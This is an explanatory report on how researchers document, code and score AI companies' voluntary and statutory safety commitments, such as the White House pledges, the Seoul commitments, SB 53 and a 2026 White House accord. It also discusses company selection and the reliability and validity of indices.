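# Documenting AI companies' safety commitments: how researchers collect, code and score them, and where the results mislead

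## What is being documented, and who documents it

Companies that build advanced AI systems make public promises about safety. They sign pledges at government summits, publish policies on how they will handle dangerous capabilities, and fill in questionnaires from international bodies. Since 2023, researchers, campaign groups and public institutes have collected this material, compared it across companies and often turned it into scores or grades. Most of the material concerns frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and a few severe risks: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control.

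### Five things that are easy to confuse

The protection of model weights is one example. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

- A commitment is a statement in which a company binds itself, at some strength, to do or not to do something. In July 2023 seven companies committed to limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs require it.
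- A policy is a document that sets out how a company intends to act. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has rules on securing weights, is one.
- A disclosure is information that a company itself makes public about its practices or risks, such as a line in a model card (the document that accompanies a new model) reporting that outside testers tried to steal the weights and failed.
- A survey answer is a company's reply to a question that somebody else wrote, for instance "How many of your staff can copy the weights?"
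- A practice is what the company does, whether or not it has said so publicly. Here it is the number of people who could in fact copy the weights this afternoon.

Researchers outside a company mostly see only the first four, which are all texts. A long policy can contain few commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as large as pausing development. Survey answers usually come from the company and go unchecked. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that runs the largest such questionnaire on AI, publishes the replies in full without reviewing or verifying them.

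A company's public statements can make its safety practices look worse or better than they are. A company may, for example, guard its model weights well and publish nothing about it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that the statements of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were better than their conduct. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

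### Where the commitments come from

The series begins in July 2023 with the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a list of eight voluntary commitments. They include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protecting model weights, marking AI-generated images and sound, and reporting publicly on what new models can and cannot do. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else then on the market. Eight more companies signed in September, and the White House changed that clause. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that the new wording covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The eight commitments therefore cover different models depending on which wording a researcher applies.

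A safety framework is a developer's published policy for identifying and managing severe risks from its most capable models. It typically names levels of dangerous ability, describes the tests that would detect them, and lists the safeguards required if they are found. Company safety frameworks date from September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its policy. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

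Also in 2023, the G7 group of large economies issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It contains eleven actions, from testing before release to protecting personal data, and its opening paragraph describes them as "voluntary guidance". Governments wrote this text, so it becomes evidence about a particular company only when that company endorses it or reports against it. In February 2025, the OECD launched the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a set of structured questions based on the eleven actions, which drew 25 reports in the first round. A second version followed in May 2026, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms, and the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it. The reporting organisations range from OpenAI and Microsoft to a preparatory school in Korea.

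At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. A few developers had already published frameworks on their own initiative, but the commitments gave researchers a list of twenty companies to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index page from late 2025, showed twelve of the twenty with a framework and six without. The remaining two had published related documents, IBM a summary of its existing governance practices and Samsung a framework for on-device AI.

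The European Commission published *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and companies may sign only part of the code, as xAI did with the safety and security chapter. The legal duties behind the code come from the EU's AI Act and bind companies whether or not they sign. A company that does not sign must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

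California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies in full to "large frontier developers", which are developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. According to KPMG, New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois adopted a third in July 2026, and its framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Voluntary pledges have continued alongside the statutes, including a further White House accord in September 2026.

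The White House, Hiroshima and Seoul texts remain voluntary. The White House commitments were to last until regulation covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, but nobody was named to decide when that had happened. The EU code is a voluntary way to meet binding duties. Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California now requires the largest developers to have one and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Most companies elsewhere still face no such rule. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most risk management initiatives as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to write some practices into law.

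A law can give a framework legal force without dictating its contents. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, but the developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this design in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so companies should design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, objects in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that such laws leave both the substance and the verification to the companies.

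The statute supports the objection on substance, but the picture on verification is more mixed. California forbids materially false statements about compliance and receives summaries of some risk assessments, but it does not require an independent audit. Illinois does, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes this as a requirement no other US jurisdiction imposes. For researchers, a framework under SB 53 is still a text written by the company it covers, though the company can now face a financial penalty for breaking it.

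### Who documents them

The simplest projects are descriptive catalogues. METR's *Common Elements* takes the twelve published frameworks, looks for nine elements in each, and prints the relevant passages. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, for example, and eight include conditions for halting development. METR gives no scores, and its index of published company policies carries a notice that listing a document does not endorse it. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have written similar catalogues. Catalogues are useful for finding out which companies address a subject, but much less informative about how firmly they do so.

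Scored assessments try to answer that second question. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, also read twelve frameworks, but scored them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they publish a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so readers can see where they disagree. In its catalogue, METR found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks, while Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies zero for internal audit. These findings are compatible because a stated intention to explore oversight counts as accountability in METR's catalogue but falls well short of the internal audit criterion.

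AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that one researcher ran largely alone, covered company behaviour beyond the frameworks. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, the researcher admitted to not feeling great about the numbers and described the site as mostly "a collection of information".

Broad indices cover even more subjects. An index here means a published set of scores or grades built from many indicators, each of which is a question on which every company is scored. For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute used public documents and a company survey to gather evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (2025)* instead measures how much companies make public about their models, so a company could in principle earn credit by fully describing a poor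 practice.

Change trackers follow documents over time. The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard records changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. Open Terms Archive uses software to track terms of service and similar documents, and since November 2025 it has checked 56 sets of terms from 12 generative AI services twice a day. Trackers exist because companies replace web pages, and someone reading a revised page may not be able to tell that an earlier version was different.

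Little of this method is new. Rebecca MacKinnon founded Ranking Digital Rights in 2013 to compare internet and telecommunications companies on free expression and privacy. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which took over the project in 2024, dates its first index to November 2015. The 2019 index ranked 24 companies on 35 indicators through a seven-step research process (Ranking Digital Rights, 2020). The index later grew to 58 indicators, with an open methodology and a chance for companies to give feedback. Ranking Digital Rights had borrowed from rankings on conflict minerals, access to medicines and carbon disclosure. Like all these projects, the AI indices use companies' published statements as a proxy for conduct that outsiders cannot inspect, because the statements are available to everyone and can be compared.

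### From practice to headline

A finding about a company's safety practices goes through several steps before it reaches the public, and error can enter at each one. Public documents describe the practices, and researchers collect those documents into a corpus. A coder, who may be a person or a language model, assigns passages in the corpus to categories, or codes, under written rules called the codebook. Someone then combines the codes into a score, which a press release or news story reduces to a sentence.

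The first omissions occur when a company writes about itself. Even an honest company leaves things out, sometimes with permission. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and the Seoul text makes a similar exception for sensitive commercial information. Collected documents can also go out of date. METR's catalogue of December 2025 quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's own index has since listed five newer versions, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4, so the catalogue no longer shows Anthropic's current rules.

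Coding requires judgement even when the text is short and current. METR counts xAI among the nine companies whose frameworks contain capability thresholds, and the passage it quotes is about thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". From that passage, a researcher would code "yes" for whether thresholds appear but "no" for whether the company has bound itself to use them.

Researchers then turn the evidence into an overall score or grade, using arithmetic or sometimes expert opinion. Stelling and colleagues attach set weights to their criteria, whereas the Future of Life Institute lets each expert decide how much an indicator matters and averages the resulting grades. The two systems could rank companies differently on the same evidence. Stelling and colleagues also warn that documented commitments may not match practice, and that they assess whether commitments are present, not how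 good they are. A headline that calls the top scorer "the safest AI company" leaves out both warnings.

Two terms from social science help sort these errors. Reliability is the degree to which different coders, or the same coder twice, give the same code. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. Suppose two people read twelve safety frameworks and note whether the word "audit" appears. They will agree almost every time, so the coding is reliable. If they publish the result as a list of companies that submit to audits, the list has poor validity, because a framework can mention audits only to say that the company may consider them one day. Suppose instead that they judge whether each company takes audits seriously. That is closer to what a reader wants to know, but the two coders will often disagree, and when they do, at least one of them is wrong.

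Agreement between coders tests only one step in producing a score, so it can be high even when the score misleads. Validity depends on every step and on how the result is used. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, companies that prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. This is arguably not a defect in a measure of transparency, since effort spent on disclosing is part of being transparent. It becomes a problem when someone reads the same score as a measure of safety.

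## What counts as a commitment

Before researchers can count or score commitments, they have to decide which sentences are commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is unusually open about this decision. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks and coded 710 commitments in them. Zhu defines a commitment as a statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". This definition uses "commit" to explain "commitment", so a coder still needs a way to tell when a sentence commits a company to something.

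The philosopher John Searle's work suggests a way to tell commitments from other statements. In *Speech Acts* (1969) and later work, he sorted utterances by what a speaker does in making them. An assertion is meant to fit the world, and is false if it doesn't. A promise obliges the speaker to make the world fit the words, and the speaker breaks it by failing to do so. It must also concern the speaker's own future act. A coder can therefore ask whether a company that made a given statement could break its word, or could only turn out to be wrong.

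Descriptions of current practice fail this test. If a model card reports two weeks of outside testing that never took place, the company has made a false statement, which may be worse than breaking a promise but is not the same thing. Predictions also fail, although they concern the future. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) quotes Anthropic's share prospectus on how errors or misalignment in autonomous systems "may result in real-world consequences". Anthropic would not be breaking a promise if that prediction turned out to be wrong. Statements of values fail because they don't name an act, so nothing the company does could breach them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes an example from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang: "Safety is how trust is earned."

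Aspirations are harder to classify. A company that says it "aims to" publish a yearly report has made a weak commitment. It has promised to try, and would break that promise by not trying, but outsiders can rarely tell whether it tried. A general hope that AI will benefit everyone, with no specific action attached, does not count as a commitment.

A document's label is a poor guide to whether it contains commitments. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten "core principles" drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with British-American relations. LaCasse's headline, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them pledges. A signature shows that a company endorses a principle, but to count the principle as a commitment, a coder still has to find something in it that the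 company will do.

Searle adds that a promise is pointless if the speaker would obviously do the thing anyway. Coders do better to ignore this condition, because they seldom know what a company would have done without the promise. A promise to continue an existing practice is also useful, since the company would break it by stopping.

### The parts of a commitment

Here is an invented commitment: "If tests show that one of our models can carry out a cyberattack without human help, our head of security will suspend outside access to it within 48 hours." The actor is the head of security, the scope is every model the company makes, and the trigger is a particular test result. The word "will" gives the strength of the obligation. The consequence, or what the company must do once the trigger occurs, is suspending outside access, and the deadline is 48 hours. If any one of these parts were missing,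 the sentence would still sound like a promise, but it would be harder for the company to break.

Real commitments often lack some of these elements. In July 2023, the journalists O'Brien and Miller noted that the White House commitments called for outside oversight without naming the actor who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. A vague trigger can be just as damaging. Google DeepMind's framework once set a threshold at AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" of research and development progress. Zhu reports that a later version changed the wording to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The framework still has a threshold, but readers can no longer estimate where it lies.

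The consequence of failing a test is separate from any penalty for ignoring the result, and a framework may state the first precisely without including the second. For Searle, a promise creates an obligation whether or not anyone can enforce it, so a statement without a penalty can still be a commitment. Coders should record enforcement separately.

Zhu treats a change to a commitment as material if it alters the actor, scope, trigger, strength or consequence, or how much the company discloses. Leaving deadlines off this list is reasonable for safety frameworks, where many duties are permanent or depend on a trigger. But pledges made at a summit or at the White House often have deadlines, and those need their own entry.

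Coders also have to decide where one commitment ends and the next begins. "We will test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks" could be one commitment or three. According to the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, whom Zhu cites, this choice affects a content analysis more than any other and is the hardest to see in the results. Zhu's data contain 392 material changes to individual commitments, which form 170 units when grouped by section. A claim that one company has made twice as many commitments as another therefore means little unless coders divided both texts by the same rule.

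### From "must" to "may"

In their handbook on reading legal texts, Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner set out the distinction lawyers make between mandatory and permissive words. Zhu builds on it to make a scale of obligation that runs from "must" down to "may". A coder would normally place "will" close to "must", "should" some way below, and "aim to" lower still.

The lowest level of the scale covers statements that a company "may" do something. In a statute, "may" gives somebody a permission they would otherwise lack, but a company needs nobody's permission to pause its own work. "We may pause" therefore adds no obligation and only tells readers that the company regards pausing as an option. Zhu codes such statements because the study measures change. If coders left them out, a commitment that went from "will" to "may" would look deleted, and one that went from "may" to "will" would look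 new. For example, OpenAI's first framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the second keeps only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. Putting both versions on one scale is useful for studying change, but counting them alike would be misleading in a table of which companies have promised something.

Sentences in the present tense raise a different problem. "We evaluate every new model for cyber abilities before release" looks like a description, and on Searle's test it would be true or false. Zhu places such sentences on the strongest rung, reasoning that policy documents normally use the descriptive present to state standing commitments. But in a model card, the same words would report what happened with one model, and Zhu leaves model cards out of the corpus because they describe implementation at a single point in time.

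Under this rule, a coder may record a permanent promise at full strength where an employee meant only to describe this year's routine. Not counting such statements seems worse, though, because a company could then avoid every commitment by writing its policy in the present tense. The rule also fits the law fairly well for large developers in California, since SB 53 requires them to comply with the framework they publish.

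Lists also need a rule. Zhu treats items after "including" as part of the scope, so dropping one is a material change. Items after "for example" only illustrate the general rule, which stands without them. A company that promises to test for "severe risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons" has guaranteed that it will test for those two, though it may test for others. If it writes "for example" instead of "including", it has guaranteed only that it will test for severe risks, and it can argue later about which risks are severe.

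The rule can be hard to apply. The revision of the DeepMind threshold changed the trigger by replacing a fixed period, 2020 to 2024, with "historical rates". It also removed the "2x", but because that figure followed an "e.g.", a strict coder might say that removing it changed nothing.

### Hard cases

Stelling and colleagues criticised the wording that a company "may consider" pausing development. This is weaker than "may" alone, because the company could satisfy it by briefly discussing a pause and would breach nothing if it never did. A coder using Zhu's definition can record the statement at the lowest level, but a researcher who wants to know which companies have promised to pause should code it as "no".

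Some pause pledges depend on what competitors do. Suppose six companies each promise to stop training larger models if the other five stop. The obligation is strong ("will stop"), and the condition does not by itself make the pledge weak, since most commitments in safety frameworks have an if-clause. But the trigger is outside each company's control, so all six could wait for one another and keep their word indefinitely without anyone pausing. Coders might disagree about whether to record a strong commitment with an unusual trigger or no real commitment to pause. The first entry is more useful, provided researchers publish the trigger next to the strength of the obligation. The Seoul promise to hold back models with intolerable risks had no clause about rivals, but OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a high-risk system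 without comparable ones, though it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

The scope of the 2023 White House commitments is a problem because it differs between the two rounds. The July text applied to models beyond the "current" industry frontier. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced the second round in September, and that round's text applied to models beyond the company's own best model. If a company whose best model was well below GPT-4 trained a better one that was still below GPT-4, the September wording would cover the new model but the July wording would not. A smaller developer might never build a model that the July wording covers.

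For a leading developer, the effect can be reversed. If "current" in the July text means July 2023, the promises cover nearly every serious model released since then, including small, cheap models that beat GPT-4 but fall short of the company's flagship. A test based on the company's own best model excludes those small models. If "current" means the day of release, the July clause covers only the few models that surpassed every earlier model in the industry. A researcher comparing all fifteen companies must then choose between holding each company to the text it signed, which puts two standards in one table, and holding some companies to a text they didn't sign.

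The same commitments include a promise to empower trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse and harmful content. The verb "commit" puts this promise high on the ladder, but a reader cannot tell what would break it. A company could point to a new manager, a larger budget or a supportive memo as proof that it had kept the promise. A codebook that scores only strength, and not precision, will overrate this promise.

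A chief executive's remark can have most parts of a commitment without appearing in any policy. In September 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman said, according to Basu, that the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The remark names an actor, an act and an end point, and Altman was in a position to speak for the company. But OpenAI alone decides when its decisions are confident, and a later remark could replace this one without leaving a revised document. Coders should probably count it as a commitment and mark it as spoken, so that readers can exclude such statements. They should be stricter with remarks about what "we all" need to do, because these commit nobody in particular.

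### A worked case: the Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It set out four layers of controls and audits but no deadlines. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and they agreed on some dates. The White House published the dates that evening through its Rapid Response 47 account on X, according to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026).

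Press accounts of the September text differ in their wording, which is why coders should work from originals. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report, says companies "must" adopt the layers, while Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) uses "should" for the four layers as a whole. Webindia123 describes companies monitoring their models around "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, which makes the list illustrative. Mascellino uses "including", which makes the list part of the scope. Duball writes that models should not access technical systems in "intended ways", where the other two have "unintended".

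The firmest words that Webindia123 quotes directly come at the end of the accord: "each of our companies are committed to doing this". If the four layers are things that companies "should" do, one coder will record four commitments of middling strength, while another will argue that the closing sentence adopts all four and raises them to the level of "will". The codes below follow the second reading, which is better because it gives the closing sentence a purpose.

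| Item | September accord | December statement | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment; ensure they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January | Strong; dates for the preparations only |
| Internal team | Empower a team to check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form a team by 31 December | Strong, dated |
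| External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Hire an external auditor by 31 December | Strong; a date for hiring, none for the audit |
| Board committee | Designate an independent committee to oversee the work and receive reports | "Will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January | Strong and undated in September; weak and dated in December |
| Shared standards | Meet regularly to set standards and best practices | No deadline | Strong, vague |
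| Future law | It "may make sense" to turn the steps into law | No deadline | Opinion, so no commitment |
| Responsibility | "We believe every company is responsible" for developing its technology safely | No deadline | Statement of values, so no commitment |

Coders are most likely to disagree about the board committee. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as writing that the companies "will aim to" have a committee meet. A coder who looks for deadlines would record an improvement, while one who looks at the verb would record a weakening. Both are right, which is a good reason to code the deadline and the verb separately. The September promise to designate a committee still stands, so the December sentence should be a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. The News International's *Trump administration’s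 latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports the aim as something the companies "must" do.

For the internal team, "empower" has become "form", which is easier to check but may also be easier to satisfy. A company only has to show that it has a team monitoring model safety, so one that had such a team before September could argue that it has nothing left to do. A strict coder would reply that the September text still applies and that the team must check the actual controls. The September accord also called for an independent assessment, whereas the December sentence calls for companies to "hire an external auditor". An outside firm may not be independent of the company that pays it, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. Whether audits actually follow depends on what companies do, so coders cannot determine it from the wording.

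The controls are the most demanding item. The September promise is to "ensure" that a model never enters a system in an unintended way, which perhaps no developer can guarantee. The December text calls for an announcement, followed by minimum standards that each company sets for itself. One coder could treat these as steps towards the September promise, and another could treat them as an easier promise that replaces it. The wording supports the first reading, since the White House presented the dates as milestones for the accord and withdrew nothing. A smaller change is from "unintended" to "unexpected" ways, which differ because a company might expect a model to break out of a test environment sometimes without intending it to.

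The December text is a White House statement that the companies agreed to certain things, so no company is binding itself in its own words. A strict coder would wait until each company repeats the promise in its own name, while a more lenient one would accept the statement because company representatives attended the meeting. Existing datasets tend to use the lenient approach. AGORA, a catalogue of AI governance documents, classes the earlier White House pledges, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), as enacted by a private-sector company. The lenient code seems right for December as well, with a note that the text is second-hand. The actor's name also needs a note, because xAI signed in September but the December statement lists SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year.

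Researchers who rely on press coverage can get different counts of commitments from the same evening's announcement. Stan lists five dated items, while Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor on deadlines for "four central goals" of a "nonbinding accord".

No item carries a penalty, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding". On Searle's account, that phrase fairly describes any sincere promise, but readers still have to judge whether this one was sincere.

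### The argument over discretionary wording

Companies have good reasons to prefer "may" and "as appropriate", including technical uncertainty. A developer writing a framework today must set rules for models that do not exist yet, using tests that may measure the wrong thing. A rigid promise could force it to run a useless test or halt a harmless model. Trump made a cruder version of this argument in September, when he told reporters that outsiders would struggle to inspect the models because "they're very complex". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the voluntary accord a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves questions open.

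Legal exposure also gives companies a reason to write weaker commitments. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty, so every "will" in the document is a possible violation, while a "may" usually is not. Lawsuits add to the pressure. Duball reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and OpenAI faces a class action after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

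Critics answer that nobody can check a promise that leaves everything to the company's judgement. Zhu points out that outside auditors compare what a developer does with what it has said it will do. A statement such as "we may take appropriate measures" gives them nothing to compare the developer's actions with. Some critics also doubt that better wording would help much. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks.

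The uncertainty argument is convincing about methods, because a company that does not know which test will work next year should not have to name it now. It is much less convincing about procedure, because a company can leave the choice of test open and still state who will choose, by what date, and whether it will publish the choice. The legal argument gives a candid account of incentives, but accepting it means conceding the critics' main point, since wording that protects a company from every claim of breach also tells readers very little about what the company will do. The December deadline for announcing a process of internal controls is a modest example of a better compromise. The companies decide what the process contains, and on 1 January 2027 anyone can check whether they have announced one.

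## Choosing the companies and collecting the documents

Before they code anything, researchers choose the companies, the documents, the languages and the cutoff date. These choices can change a result as much as the coding can. For example, the share of AI companies with a published safety framework is 12 out of 12 among the companies that Stelling and colleagues scored, 12 out of 20 among the signatories of the Seoul commitments, and 5 out of 9 in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index.

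### Which companies

The simplest approach is to include every company that signed a pledge. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. This approach is fair in that it holds companies only to promises they made, but it leaves out xAI, Mistral and all the Chinese developers, which never signed. It also includes companies to which some of the promises barely apply. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero for the security of model weights, but according to the study, some signatories largely do not develop models. The low average for that commitment, 17%, therefore partly reflects which companies signed.

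Lists of signatories can also change. AGORA's copy of the Seoul text from the UK and Republic of Korea governments dates from 22 September 2024 and lacks the four companies that joined later. According to METR, Magic and Nvidia had each published a framework by December 2025, while 01.AI and Minimax had not. The choice of list barely changes the share of companies with a framework here, which is 10 out of 16 on the old list and 12 out of 20 on the new one.

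Stelling and colleagues included only companies that had published a framework. This left out six Seoul signatories that had promised one but never produced it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu, now known as Z.ai. It also left out Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. The study names all eight in a footnote, but its averages, including the median score of 18%, cover only companies that kept their promise to publish. Counting the six missing signatories as zeros would lower the median to 13.5%, and adding IBM and Samsung, whose documents METR does not class as full frameworks, would lower it to 10.5%. Zero may be too harsh for a company without a framework, but leaving such companies out makes the industry look better than it is.

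The Future of Life Institute mainly selects companies with the most capable models. For the July 2026 edition of its index, it consulted the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models, as it stood on 11 April. It also considered whether companies were still investing in frontier systems, and it required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The selection leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all have frameworks, and includes four companies without one. The institute also used its judgement in keeping DeepSeek for one more edition because of the company's sustained investment, although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time. DeepSeek released a new model after the selection date. Europe's result depends entirely on Mistral, the only European company in the index, which finished last.

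Some researchers choose by country and count models instead of companies. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 of them had a published safety result that could be matched to the specific model, and that only nine had one by launch. The 3.6% can't be converted into a share of companies, because the 31 results could come from one company or from all nine. A company that releases dozens of minor models and tests only its flagship will also have a low percentage. The sample has no American or European companies, so it can't show whether Chinese developers disclose less than others.

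Researchers interested in business more broadly can sample the largest firms by market value, as *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) did with 200 companies. Only companies with publicly traded shares have a market value in this sense, so the sample omits OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

| Selection rule | Study | Sample | Some of those left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the White House commitments | *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* | 16 companies | xAI, Mistral, Chinese developers |
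| Published a framework | Stelling and colleagues | 12 companies | Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek |
| Most capable models, with a regional minimum | Future of Life Institute | 9 companies | Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| Leading developers in one country | SemiAnalysis, reported by China Economic Review | 857 models from 9 companies | Developers outside China |
| Largest by market value | Saeri and colleagues | 200 companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek |

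Only five companies appear in both the Future of Life Institute's index and Stelling and colleagues' assessment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A statement about "AI companies" based on one study may well be false of the companies in the other.

The right choice of companies depends on the question. Signatories are the right group for testing whether a pledge worked, and makers of the most capable models are a sensible group for studying severe risks. Companies that have published safety frameworks are fine for comparing what the frameworks contain, but they are a poor basis for claims about the whole industry because they were selected for doing part of what the study measures.

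### The MIT FutureTech study

Saeri and colleagues, most of them at the research group MIT FutureTech, describe their search in unusual detail. They wanted to know whether large companies publicly acknowledge the risks of AI, which means stating that a risk exists or is relevant, whether or not they describe a response. Acknowledging a risk is a form of disclosure and does not commit a company to any action.

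The researchers ranked companies by market value on 15 December 2025, then took all of the top 100 and a random 100 from those ranked 101 to 1,000. To estimate a figure for the top 1,000, they counted each top-100 company once and each randomly drawn company nine times, because the 100 drawn represented 900. The published results imply that about 65 of the random 100 acknowledged no AI risk. Adding the 32 such companies in the top 100 gives an estimate of (32 + 9 × 65) / 1,000, or about 62%.

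To choose search terms for the companies' websites, the researchers tested different keywords on a set of documents they already knew were relevant, drawn from ten varied companies. They judged each set of keywords by its sensitivity, the proportion of the known relevant documents it finds, and its precision, the proportion of its results that are relevant. If a company has ten relevant documents and a search returns fifty pages, nine of them relevant, the search has a sensitivity of 90% and a precision of 18%. The researchers prioritized sensitivity, which makes sense at this stage because a person can discard irrelevant pages later but won't see relevant pages that the search missed.

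In the final version, the researchers ran two searches on each company's main website, one for "AI" with "framework" and one for "AI" with any word from a list that included "governance", "ethics" and "bias". They kept the first 80 results per company in Google's order and screened 13,999 results, an average of 70 per company, which suggests that many companies reached the limit. For those companies, Google's ranking affected which results the researchers saw.

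Nothing relevant had turned up for several companies, so the researchers also fetched every company's latest annual report by hand. American companies must describe their main risks in these reports, so the reports are likely to mention AI. Next, language-model agents searched other sites, such as those of subsidiaries, and found 82 of the documents in the final corpus.

A language model screened the search results and recommended which to include. A person then made every final decision, reading the recommended inclusions in full and scanning the recommended exclusions for mistakes. This check was needed because the model's recommendations matched human reviewers' decisions in only 80% of 86 test cases, a weak result for a model working alone. The process saves a lot of work, but the person could miss a relevant document that the model had recommended excluding, since those documents were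 only scanned.

The final corpus contained 539 documents, 223 of them annual reports, but the paper's earlier counts imply 548. The researchers selected 637 records and failed to retrieve 89 because of broken links, duplicates or newer versions. The paper also gives two totals for English-language documents, 532 and 541. Both differences are nine, so the same nine documents probably dropped out at a step that the paper does not describe. Nine documents are unlikely to change the results much, but a table of how many documents entered and left at each step would have shown where they dropped out.

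In June 2026 the researchers emailed the 178 companies they had contact details for and invited them to correct the list of documents. Of these emails, 173 arrived, but only 16 companies replied. Asking was worthwhile because a company knows its own publications best. However, a company's failure to reply doesn't show that its list was complete, since an unexpected email to an investor relations address is easy to ignore.

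#### What they found

Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Among the top 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%. The interval accounts for random sampling error but not for any documents the search missed, and including those would probably lower the estimate.

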